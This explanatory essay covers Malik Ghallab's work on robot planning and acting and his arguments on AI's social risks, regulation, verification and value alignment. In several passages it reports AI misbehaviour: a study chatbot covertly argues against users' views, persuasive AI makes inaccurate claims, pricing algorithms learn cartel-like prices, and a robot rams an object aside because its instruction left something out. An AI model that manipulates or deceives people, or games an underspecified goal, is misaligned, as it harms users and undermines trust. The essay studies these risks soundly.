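# Malik Ghallab on the societal risks and responsible governance of AI and robotics

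## Ghallab's career and his research on machines that plan and act

Malik Ghallab is a roboticist and artificial intelligence researcher at LAAS-CNRS, a Toulouse laboratory of the CNRS, France's national research organisation. He specialises in automated planning, which means computing in advance which actions will lead from a present state to a goal. His background is in a kind of AI where engineers write out a robot's options explicitly and a program searches among them, which differs a good deal from the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Since 2019, when he published a position paper on responsible AI, he has also written about the effects of AI on society. His LAAS-CNRS staff page lists a seminar he gave in February 2026 on how to keep a machine's behaviour consistent with human goals and values.

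### Career

Ghallab was born in Casablanca in 1951 and moved to France in 1971, according to his CV on AMiner, a website that aggregates researchers' profiles. At LAAS he joined research that Georges Giralt had begun in the late 1970s. Giralt founded the laboratory's robotics and AI group and designed its mobile robot Hilare in 1977, according to a lecture summary from the Collège de France. Ghallab headed the group from January 1995 to April 2000. From April 2001 to April 2006 he ran Robea, a national interdisciplinary robotics programme that supported 33 research projects and involved over 100 academic laboratories.

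He directed LAAS as a whole from 2003 to 2006. In 2007 he joined the general management of Inria, the French national institute for computer science and applied mathematics, as its executive for research, technology transfer and innovation. A note in *L'Inria a 40 ans* (2007), an Inria publication by Griset, Cosnard and Ghallab, confirms both the LAAS years and the move. According to his CV, he left Inria in August 2010. The CV is also the only source for the exact dates of his time at the robotics group and Robea, though an author note from his 2004 textbook, reproduced on the bookseller's site UCulture, describes him as head of Robea and director of LAAS.

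Linköping University's *Honorary Doctors* page lists Ghallab as a 2008 honorary doctor. He is also a fellow of the European AI association EurAI, formerly ECCAI, according to an undated biography from LIG, a computer science laboratory in Grenoble. The association began electing fellows in 1999 and limits their number to 3% of its member societies' total membership, according to EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program*.

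### From planning to deliberation

To get a robot through a closed door, a planning program needs very little information about the door. Its model contains one action, "open the door", with a precondition (the robot is at the door and the door is closed) and an effect (the door is open). This is a descriptive model, which specifies what an action changes but not how the robot does it. Leaving out that detail is useful because a planner may have to compare an enormous number of action sequences, and it can do so quickly only if each step is a small, well-defined change of state.

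When the robot reaches the door, the single action becomes a series of decisions. The robot has to find the handle, choose a grip, turn, and pull or push. It has to check whether the door moved, and do something else if it did not. Ghallab and his co-authors call this part acting. It needs an operational model, which specifies how to carry out an action step by step in a situation that may change as the robot acts.

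In their survey *Deliberation for autonomous robots* (2017), Ghallab and his LAAS colleague Félix Ingrand use "deliberation" to mean a robot's reasoned choice of actions. They analyse five deliberation functions: planning, acting, monitoring, observing and learning. When a robot opens a door, observing means locating the handle and establishing whether the door is shut. Monitoring means comparing what happened with what the robot's model predicted, for instance noticing that the handle turned but the door stayed put. Learning means using past attempts to improve the models or the choices, such as which grip tends to work on which handle. Their companion paper, *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), instead lists planning, acting, perceiving, monitoring and goal reasoning, with no separate entry for learning.

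Ghallab's three textbooks with Dana Nau of the University of Maryland and Paolo Traverso, a researcher in Trento, broaden in scope in a similar way. The first, *Automated Planning: Theory and Practice*, is about planning and came out in 2004, according to dblp's *Malik Ghallab* page. In June 2013, Ghallab told a workshop on planning and robotics that the field should take the actor's perspective. In his talk, *Acting is the Purpose of Planning* (Ghallab, 2013), he presented the plan as serving the robot's activity. He added that this was "not a novel research path".

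The second book, *Automated Planning and Acting* (2016), made this change. Ghallab and his two co-authors explain in the preface that they chose their material by "putting the integration of planning and acting at the forefront". The book covers learning in one section of a chapter called "Other Deliberation Functions", which also covers perceiving and monitoring. The third book, *Acting, Planning and Learning* (2025), added learning to the title and put acting before planning. Learning was not a new interest for Ghallab, who had been publishing since 2001 on how robots can learn to combine sensing and movement.

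### One model in place of two

A robot that both plans and acts has usually had one model for planning and another for acting, and someone has to keep the two consistent. Suppose a programmer rewrites the door-opening code so that the robot can push with its forearm while its gripper is full. If the planner's model still requires an empty gripper, the planner will rule out routes that the robot could take. The opposite mismatch is worse, because the planner then plans routes through doors that the robot cannot open.

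In *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models*, Patra, Mason, Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2020) give three reasons for no longer using separate models for planning and acting. First, planning and acting depend on each other too closely for separate models to serve them well. Second, the mapping between the models is complex and hard to prove consistent, yet safety-critical uses such as self-driving cars require that proof. (The limits of such guarantees later became a theme of Ghallab's public writing.) Third, models take a lot of work to write, so one is better than two. That model can't be purely descriptive, because a robot can't run on it, so they let the planner work directly with the operational model.

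### How the acting engine RAE handles a task

The acting half of the system is RAE, the Refinement Acting Engine. It uses a library of handwritten methods. Each method has a task, a precondition, and a body, which is an ordinary computer program with loops and conditionals. For the task of opening a door, the library might have one method for pulling, one for pushing, and one for doors that are already ajar.

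1. The task arrives. RAE updates its picture of the world from the sensors and collects the methods whose preconditions hold. If the door is closed, pulling and pushing qualify and the method for an ajar door does not.
2. RAE selects one method and opens a record for the task. The record holds the method, the line of the program that RAE has reached, and a list of methods that have already failed.
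3. RAE works through the program line by line. When a line is a primitive action, such as closing the gripper, RAE sends it to the robot's control software and tracks whether it is running, done or failed. When a line is a smaller task, such as "grasp the handle", RAE selects a method for that task too and stacks a new record on top of the old one. This is the refinement in the engine's name.
4. If an action fails, say because the gripper slips off the handle, the method that contains it fails as well. RAE adds the method to the failed list, updates the state again, and looks for an alternative.
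5. If no alternative remains, the failure moves up one level. A robot with no way left to grasp the handle abandons the pulling method and tries some other way of opening the door. RAE reports failure only when the original task has run out of methods.

While one task waits for the gripper to close, RAE keeps working on other tasks, so the robot can respond to an alarm while opening a door.

Patra and colleagues stress that the fourth step differs from ordinary backtracking. A robot cannot return to an earlier state the way a chess program can return to an earlier position when it gives up on a line of play. In their example, a door's state variable can have the value closed, open or "cracked", meaning ajar. A failed pull may well leave the door ajar. The method for ajar doors then applies and the earlier methods may not, so RAE collects the candidates again each time.

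### How the planner UPOM ranks the methods

On its own, RAE takes the first applicable method in an order the programmer set beforehand. UPOM replaces this order with a forecast. The planner first appeared in the conference paper *Integrating Acting, Planning and Learning in Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) and adapts UCT, a search technique common in game-playing programs.

UPOM runs the methods themselves in simulation. It starts from a simplified copy of the current state, in which an exact position might become "at the door", and then steps through a candidate method's program. At each action, it randomly draws an outcome, which may be failure, from a simulator or a table of probabilities. At each smaller task, it picks a method and steps through that method too. Each pass, called a rollout, ends in success, in failure, or at a depth limit, where UPOM uses an estimate for the rest.

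Patra and colleagues define two ways of scoring a rollout. The success ratio gives a rollout 1 if every action works and 0 otherwise, and efficiency divides that score by the rollout's total cost. The two scores can favour different methods. In an invented example for the door, grasping, turning and pulling work with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 and cost 2 units each. The average score over many rollouts approaches 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65 for success and 0.65 / 6 ≈ 0.11 for efficiency. A more careful method first drives to a better angle, which costs 6 more units and raises the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9. Its success ratio is higher, at about 0.81, but its efficiency is only 0.81 / 12 ≈ 0.07. The robot would therefore choose the careful method if its designer scored rollouts by success ratio, but not if the designer used efficiency.

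Rollouts take time, so UPOM has to decide which candidate to simulate next. It tries every method once. After that it picks the one with the highest value of

Q(m) + C × √(log N(task) / N(m))

where Q(m) is the method's average score so far, N(m) is the number of times UPOM has simulated it, and N(task) is the number of simulations for the task as a whole. The second term is large for methods with few simulations, so a method that was unlucky at first gets another chance. The constant C sets how much weight this has. UPOM repeats the process at increasing depth, and RAE can interrupt it at any moment and take the best method found so far. Patra and colleagues also train neural networks on simulated cases. One supplies a choice when there is no time to plan, and another supplies the estimate at the depth limit.

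UPOM also takes later steps into account when it scores a way of doing the current one. If the robot has to carry a tray through the door, a method that opens the door well will still score poorly if it leaves the robot badly placed to pick up the tray.

UPOM's choice provably converges on the best method as the number of rollouts approaches infinity. The proof assumes no depth limit and a world that changes only through the robot's own actions. A door in a busy corridor breaks the second assumption because other people may come through it. UPOM's simulations do not anticipate this, so RAE has to deal with it when it happens. The proof also requires the simulated outcomes to match the real probabilities, which is hard to achieve for a physical robot.

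### The 2025 trials on a physical robot

In simulated test domains, Patra and colleagues found that UPOM and the learned guidance significantly improved the efficiency and robustness of acting. Five years later, in *Acting and Planning with Hierarchical Operational Models on a Mobile Robot*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested the system on hardware for the first time, using Mobipick, a wheeled robot with a camera on its single arm. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso are again co-authors, and most of the others work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Osnabrück.

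The robot had to collect objects from two tables and deliver them to a third, without knowing beforehand where the objects were. Throughout the task, it faced choices like the door-opening one. It could carry objects singly or load them into a box, start with either table, and choose a camera angle before grasping an object. For the camera angle, the simulation checked whether the whole object would be in view. On the real robot, a neural network then estimated the object's position from the image.

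Lima and colleagues made two changes to the earlier system. A rollout that fails halfway now keeps the credit for objects already delivered, instead of scoring zero. RAE may also repeat a failed method a set number of times before discarding it, which suits tasks such as navigation or opening a sticking door, where a second attempt often works. The reward R for each delivered object is multiplied by c₁ + c₂e^(−kC), where C is the cost accumulated so far, k sets the rate of decay, and c₁ and c₂ sum to 1, so early deliveries count for more. UPOM ran 100 rollouts for each subtask, which took about one second.

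| Trial | Objects collected | Utility | Planning time | Acting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box available | 4 of 4 | 47.45 | 42 s | 500 s |
| Box unavailable | 4 of 4 | 32.09 | 41 s | 549 s |
| Objects spread out | 2 of 4 | 27.69 | 22 s | 359 s |
| Arm failure | 3 of 4 | 27.49 | not given | 396 s |
| Navigation failure | 3 of 4 | 35.83 | 29 s | 453 s |
| Perception failure | 3 of 4 | 32.73 | 29 s | 425 s |

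In the first two trials, the robot finished 49 seconds faster with the box than without it. Although the utility function gave no reward for using the box, the robot used it because rollouts with the box delivered objects sooner.

Recovery from failure was more mixed. In the navigation trial, the robot failed three times to reach a table, switched to another, and later returned to the first and collected objects there, as RAE is designed to do. In the arm trial, a cable snagged and triggered the emergency stop, and a human operator had to step in while RAE kept retrying. The robot finished the task, but its recovery depended partly on the operator.

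Lima and colleagues ran six trials, each once and under different conditions, which is too few to establish a success rate. They also ran no comparison with a conventional planner, or with RAE using its fixed order of methods, so it is unclear how much UPOM's simulations helped on the real robot. The simulations helped little early in each trial, because looking for objects earns no reward and the first rollouts ended before earning any. When that happens, RAE falls back on a method it has not yet tried.

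The single shared model also has drawbacks. Engineers had to write a simulated version of every low-level routine and a way to detect whether the routine had succeeded, and human experts had to supply the costs and probabilities. Lima and colleagues concede that these estimates may be inaccurate, but say they need only be realistic enough to rank the options.

Perception failures caused the missing objects in three of the four incomplete trials. In one, the detector's confidence in a mustard container fell below the threshold of 0.5, so the robot never added the container to its world model and RAE continued without it. Lima and colleagues have no remedy for this yet and expect that one would need a different modelling approach. More rollouts would not help, because UPOM can only simulate actions on objects that the robot has already detected.

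## The social risks of AI and the case for regulation

In the planning system described above, an engineer chooses whether to score the robot's options by success or efficiency, and that choice can change what the robot does. In his 2019 position paper on responsible AI, Ghallab made a similar point about software that advises people. He wrote that a recommendation is rational only relative to some criterion, which may not match the user's priorities. A shopping assistant may be designed to rank products by the seller's profit margin.

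The paper has two aims. The first is to steer AI research towards socially useful applications, such as interpreting satellite images for farming or sharing data on epidemics. Ghallab argues that investors neglect the risky early stages of such projects because they want high and rapid returns, so he asks for more public money and for research that combines AI with other disciplines. The second is to reduce the harm AI can do. He sorts the risks into three classes: the safety of critical systems such as surgical devices and driverless cars, the security and privacy of individual users, and social risks. He adds that the classes overlap and that many of the problems are not exclusive to AI.

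### Privacy and data trusts

Ghallab worries about privacy because people now do so much through AI. A voice assistant builds a profile of its user to interpret requests, and people who avoid such devices still leave a trace when they walk past cameras with facial recognition. Engineers already know how to protect much of this data, but Ghallab thinks companies often fail to do so because economic incentives are weak and regulators demand too little.

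The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, strengthens individual rights, but Ghallab points out that it gives users little say over the models of behaviour that platforms build from the combined data of millions of people. These models are an important source of revenue. A user can in theory decide what happens to her own records, but withdrawing them would barely change a model. Ghallab therefore suggests more legal and technical work on data trusts, accountable bodies that would stand between users and platforms and make their contract less one-sided.

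### Individual acceptance and social acceptability

A company can demonstrate individual acceptance with sales figures, because all it means is that enough people buy or use the product. Ghallab considers social acceptability much harder to achieve. A society judging a technology by this standard has to:

- take the long term into account, including effects on future generations;
- consider social cohesion, which covers employment, the sharing of resources, inclusion and social recognition;
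- respect human rights and the historical, social, cultural and ethical values of the community;
- consider global constraints, such as the environment and international relations.

Ghallab repeated the distinction in an October 2019 interview with CNRS Le Journal, *Un forum mondial pour une intelligence artificielle responsable*, and said that knowledge of these effects was sometimes patchy. The 2019 paper does not rank the four conditions, and they can conflict. For example, an AI tutor might widen access to education but use a lot of energy. In the interview, Ghallab called public debate on such questions essential, but that leaves open who should decide and how much evidence they need.

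AI companions show why individual acceptance of a technology should be distinguished from its effects on social cohesion. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 33% said they had used AI as a companion, which is substantial individual acceptance. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, which bears on social cohesion. Gallup's researchers warn that they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, whether AI changes people's social lives, or whether something else explains the link. About 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI companions have not left most young people without friends.

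Experiments can provide stronger evidence of causation. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Some participants said they asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

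The effect is small, and the researchers found no significant change in participants' emotional state or broader well-being. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may explain part of the difference, although the control group's one-day break was meant to limit this. The study is not a test of AI companions, since 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. I would not have predicted an effect from that kind of use, and usage figures could not have revealed it.

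### How the social risks arise

Ghallab separates deliberate bias from hidden bias. A recommender system may favour certain products or political messages by design, and he wants its operator to tell users so. Hidden bias is harder to address because it enters through the training data of systems that are supposed to be neutral. If a firm trains a recruitment tool on its past hires, and its managers used to prefer men, the tool can learn that preference even if no one intended it. Ghallab calls for better methods of auditing fairness and for rules that make such audits part of certification.

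AI adds new tools to the old practice of manipulation. A device can observe how someone behaves, model what influences them, and adjust what it shows them next. Ghallab expects dubious uses to continue as long as they are profitable and unregulated. He returned to the subject in a 2024 note, *GPT et les grands modèles du langage en Intelligence Artificielle*, on large language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind chatbots. He describes machines that speak our language, know a good deal about the person they are talking to, and may steer that person towards questionable goals. He regards this as a threat to human autonomy and freedom.

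The 2019 paper discusses democracy only briefly. Ghallab cites the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, and refers readers to other authors. More recent research documents a different technique, impersonation. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) found political themes in 71 of the 112 entries in its dataset. In 58 entries, the content misrepresented prominent politicians, most often through fake video or audio. These counts do not show whether the material changed anyone's mind.

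Ghallab's economic example is pricing software. Suppose two petrol stations each use a program that tries out prices and learns which earn the most. When one program cuts its price, it wins customers for a day, until the other follows and both earn less. After enough rounds, both may learn to keep prices high. Drivers then pay roughly what a cartel would charge, although the owners never made an agreement. Ghallab also mentions high-frequency trading, whose capacity to destabilise markets was poorly understood. He thinks both cases show that AI tools can observe, model and steer a market in real time, which undermines the argument that markets should stay unregulated because nobody can know or control them.

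AI weapons are hard to control because the technology moves so easily from civilian to military use. Controls like those on nuclear weapons are impractical for software and components that anyone can buy, and the relatively low cost makes such weapons accessible to rogue groups. Many scientists have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the UN came to support the call. Ghallab wrote that as of 2024 there was still no international agreement, and that the most powerful nations firmly opposed one while developing the weapons themselves.

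### Jobs and people's place in society

In 2019, Ghallab cited an OECD study of 21 countries that put 9% of jobs at high risk of automation and 20 to 25% at medium risk. He considered the available studies insufficient but thought they converged on a substantial reduction in jobs in the short to medium term. He argued that unemployment benefits would not be an adequate answer because governments designed them for temporary fluctuations.

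Seven years later, the evidence suggests a narrower effect. In August 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. France's central bank reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. A firm can produce this pattern by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone.

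These studies have not shown the large overall loss of jobs. Their findings fit better with the concern about inclusion that Ghallab developed in the 2024 note. He argues that if machines rapidly take over skilled, creative and rewarding work, people will begin to question their role and value, and society may come to treat some of them as superfluous. He thinks this can legitimately be seen as an attack on human dignity. Income support alone would not solve this, because people can have enough money and still have no recognised place in society.

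This is also why he complains that most AI ethics is "individualiste". The usual topics are bias, privacy, transparency and data ownership. A company could replace its call centre with a chatbot that handles all of these well, and the assessment would still omit the effect on the town where the staff used to work. The label is a little unfair to research on bias, which is often about the treatment of whole groups. Ghallab's point that researchers had studied the wider social effects less is also weaker now that there are large studies of AI's influence on employment, loneliness and political opinion.

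### The argument for experimenting before deployment

Ghallab's case for regulation, and for a particular way of preparing it, runs as follows.

1. Voluntary ethics is not enough. Guidelines and company commitments are useful, but corporations will naturally pursue their own interests within the law.
2. Regulation is slow. It takes decades to understand a problem, educate people about it and build up the social forces that can impose rules.
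3. Technology now moves much faster than that.
4. Nobody has a model that can predict the social and economic effects of a given deployment.
5. Society therefore has to act early, and should learn about the effects through social experiments before a technology spreads.

In the CNRS Le Journal interview, he added that governments should not hesitate to apply the precautionary principle where necessary. The principle lets them restrict something that may cause serious harm before the proof is complete.

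Lawmakers have moved faster than the second premise implies. In the 2024 note, Ghallab already described the EU's AI Act as recently approved. In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, as the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

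But these state laws deal mainly with safety at a small number of large companies. A gradual fall in junior hiring, or a slight loss of contact between friends, is not an incident that a company could report within 72 hours. For the social risks that most concern Ghallab, most of the delay may come before legislators even consider them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan challenge the third premise in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. If a hospital needs years to reorganise its work around a new system, regulators can use some of that time to act. This argument seems more persuasive for hospitals than for AI companions, because a teenager can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, without any organisation having to change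 first. The three researchers also want institutional reform, so they disagree with Ghallab more about how much time there is than about whether to act.

### What the persuasion experiments add

Research on political persuasion is a good test of the last two steps, because several teams have tried to measure the same risk in different ways. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a UK policy proposal, discuss it by text with an AI or a human, and rate it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, where people could donate up to £1, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

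AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell them apart. This lends some support to Ghallab's first premise, since a company has little commercial reason to correct errors its audience does not notice.

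In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that AI was more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). These findings would alarm a regulator, but participants in such studies have agreed to a conversation about politics, which few people seek out in ordinary life.

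Kalla then helped to run a study closer to ordinary use, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Over eight weeks, this shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 shift from a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, the equivalent figures are 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

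Even the large effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world. This lack of evidence is weaker support than a measured effect close to zero, since successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot.

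Ghallab fears manipulation, which Simon (2026) distinguishes from persuasion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Persuasion offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation deceives them. The stealth chatbot is closer to manipulation because it hid its purpose, and it had very little effect. But it argued about only one economic policy, so the result is weaker evidence about a system that exploits someone's loneliness to sell them a subscription.

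The design of a social experiment matters a great deal to Ghallab's proposal. A quick trial of one conversation would have misled a regulator about the effects of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The longer study was feasible and much more informative, and a government could require a similar one before a product's general release.

Even a good trial would miss some effects. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies supplying persuasive AI could gain power by choosing which positions their models promote, and a trial that measures individual users' opinions would not detect this. Other effects may take years to develop. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while daily time spent on it made no difference. A product has no long-standing users to study before its release, so regulators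 would have to keep measuring its effects after release, when restricting it is harder.

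## Verification, value alignment and human responsibility

A long trial can measure what a chatbot does to its users. With a surgical robot or a driverless car, people also want evidence beforehand that the machine will work. Engineers get it from verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, and validation, which shows that the specification fits the system's real use. In his 2019 position paper, Ghallab wrote that these methods should allow engineers to:

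- state formally which assumptions about the environment have to hold for the system to work correctly;
- specify what the system should do and where its limits lie;
- determine how reliable it is, including its probability of error, its false positives and its sensitivity to uncertain data.

Ghallab considers verification methods well advanced for closed environments that engineers can model accurately. A lift controller, for example, works in a building with a fixed number of floors and doors. Driverless cars work in environments that nobody can model completely, and he lists four open problems for these: quantifying uncertainty, monitoring assumptions while the system runs, deriving a whole system's guarantees from those of its parts, and verifying a system that keeps learning.

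### The four problems on a foggy road

Suppose a hypothetical car has a planner that is proven to command a stop in time whenever it receives an obstacle's position. The car's sensors detect 99.9% of obstacles, and its brakes work 99.99% of the time. If these failures are independent, the car handles 1 × 0.999 × 0.9999 ≈ 99.89% of its encounters and fails in about 11 of 10,000. If fog cuts detection to 95%, the car fails in about 500 of 10,000 encounters, even though the proof about the planner is still valid.

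The 99.9% came from test drives, so it applies to the weather and roads of those drives. Quantifying uncertainty means estimating how reliable such a figure is in other conditions, given the data and the type of model behind it. Ghallab's own example is medical diagnosis, where a model may be used on patients unlike those in its training data.

Monitoring could help a great deal. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, the car fails in about 21 of 10,000 encounters overall, and nearly half of those failures happen in fog. A car that recognised fog and slowed down could avoid many of them, but it has to recognise the fog with the same sensors that the fog impairs.

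The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor, but composing guarantees then becomes difficult. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of obstacles in fog. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only 0.25% of the time, and failures drop from 500 to about 26. If fog makes both miss the same obstacles, the second sensor doesn't reduce failures. Each sensor's reliability is the same in both cases, so an engineer can't calculate the car's reliability from those figures alone.

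If a car keeps learning after it has been tested, its original test results become less reliable. An update that improves its detection of cyclists might make it worse at detecting fallen branches, and the old tests would not show this.

Ghallab expected many deployments to go ahead before anyone had solved these problems. He also noted that some limits are mathematical, because certain questions about programs and learning are undecidable or take too long to compute. He advised making designers and users aware of the limits and being careful about rapid deployment.

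### Waymo and the public's tolerance of machine error

In Ghallab's view, good average performance may not be enough for the public to accept autonomous systems. He wrote in 2019 that people naturally find a victim of an autonomous system much less acceptable than a victim of human error. He also thought the hoped-for reduction in road accidents was still hard to quantify.

The robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. This is the company's own analysis, but the difference is large.

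That same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time in 2026, and continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of November it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops.

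The ban fits Ghallab's remark only loosely. The state acted against a fleet with a good average record because of incidents that injured nobody, which looks stricter than its treatment of human drivers. But since nobody was hurt, the episode can't show how people would compare a victim of a self-driving car with a victim of a careless driver. Regulators also had a good reason to be strict. A software fault can affect every car that runs it, whereas if one person misreads a road closure, the next driver may well read it correctly. And an average over 270 million miles is weak evidence about rare situations such as a closed freeway, just as the 99.9% in the example is weak evidence about fog.

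### Language models and knowledge-based systems

Engineers can prove things about the car's planner because people wrote down what it knows. A language model has no such list of facts to inspect. In his 2024 note, Ghallab compares the two approaches, and his main contrasts are these:

| | Language models | Knowledge-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Huge, unsorted, untraceable | Narrow, each item identifiable |
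| Where it comes from | Learning from available documents | Formal specification by people |
| Reasoning | Shallow | Deep |
| Process | Opaque | Intelligible |
| Results | Unreliable | Correct and provable |
| Extension to new domains | Easier | Difficult |

Ghallab explains that a reasoning system can be correct relative to the knowledge people give it and still be wrong about the world. A route planner with no record that a bridge is closed may produce a route across it that is valid given its data.

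Ghallab is fairly generous to language models. In one of his examples, a user asks GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The model arranges the eggs in a square on the book, to spread the weight, and lays the laptop on top as a flat base for the bottle. Ghallab finds the plan's logic sound, though some of its comments are absurd. A conventional planner could not start until someone had formalised the shape, weight and rigidity of every object.

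In another of his examples of this weakness, a model is trained on sequences of at most 50 symbols to tell whether a symbol occurs an odd or even number of times. It does well up to that length but deteriorates quickly on much longer sequences, although a child who can count would have no trouble with them.

Ghallab therefore wants researchers to combine the two, so that a system can learn by itself and converse naturally but also give well-founded arguments. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, was already a partial example. It trains on its own mathematical proofs, keeping only those it can verify in a formal language, and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

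### What the machine-checked proofs of 2026 guarantee

Two years later, the same combination produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found it with Claude, the company's language model. He released it on November 20, 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

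Lean's users certified the proof a day later. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe checking that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. They used several independent checkers to confirm the proof's validity. Two of these have been proved never to accept an invalid proof, as long as set theory is sound.

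None of this required anyone to trust Claude. A language model can produce any number of bad steps as long as a narrow, provable program rejects them, and this strongly supports Ghallab's proposal. The result also counts against his table, which describes language models' reasoning as "shallow". That description is no longer reasonable if one of them can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof also shows that two qualities Ghallab lists together can occur separately, since it is provable but not yet intelligible. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages and that the checks do not explain the proof. The number theorist Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the result with his own checks, and later confirmed a version of only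 76,000 lines. But his 265-page draft explanation, dated November 22, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Unlike mathematicians, a patient deciding about surgery cannot wait for a better explanation. Ghallab asked in 2019 that decision-support systems justify their answers in terms the user understands.

The Riemann hypothesis was also unusually easy to specify, because its statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Software rarely comes with such a precise specification. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Verification used to take much more work. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, took 20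 person-years.

The guarantees for the "123 secure libraries" cover only 239 fuzz-test entry points, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library many strange inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that these programs exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The proofs assume a single-threaded program and a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip running Linux. They do not cover functions that the test programs never call, and an image library that returned the wrong picture without crashing would still pass.

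A Google team went further with Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof that the protocol's reference code has properties such as forward secrecy, which protects old messages if someone later steals a key. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of chip behaviour that people have to trust. That is only one line for every 250 lines of proof, but a mistake in those lines could leave a flaw that no checker would detect.

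Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so this conclusion suits them, but the Signal and fuzz-test examples support it. Ghallab took a similar position in 2019, when he put formally stated assumptions at the top of his list. AI can now do much of the proving, but it is much less clear who could write a specification of "drive safely in fog", or of good conduct in general.

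### Whether machines can learn human values

Value alignment means making a machine's behaviour consistent with human goals and values. In CNRS News' *AI needs to align with human values* (2025), the roboticist Raja Chatila gives an example of how it fails. Someone tells a robot to reach the edge of a table as fast as possible while avoiding an object in the middle. The robot rams the object out of the way because the instruction left out something that seems obvious to people.

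In the long version of his 2024 note, Ghallab doubts that anyone can build machines that are aligned by construction. The shorter printed version omits this argument. He writes that a machine would have to learn our values from what we specify or from how we behave, and that neither gives it a consistent picture. After centuries of moral effort, people stated some of their values in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, yet they regularly violate those rights and still cannot enforce them. He thinks it even more doubtful that society could pause technical development until all its machines were aligned.

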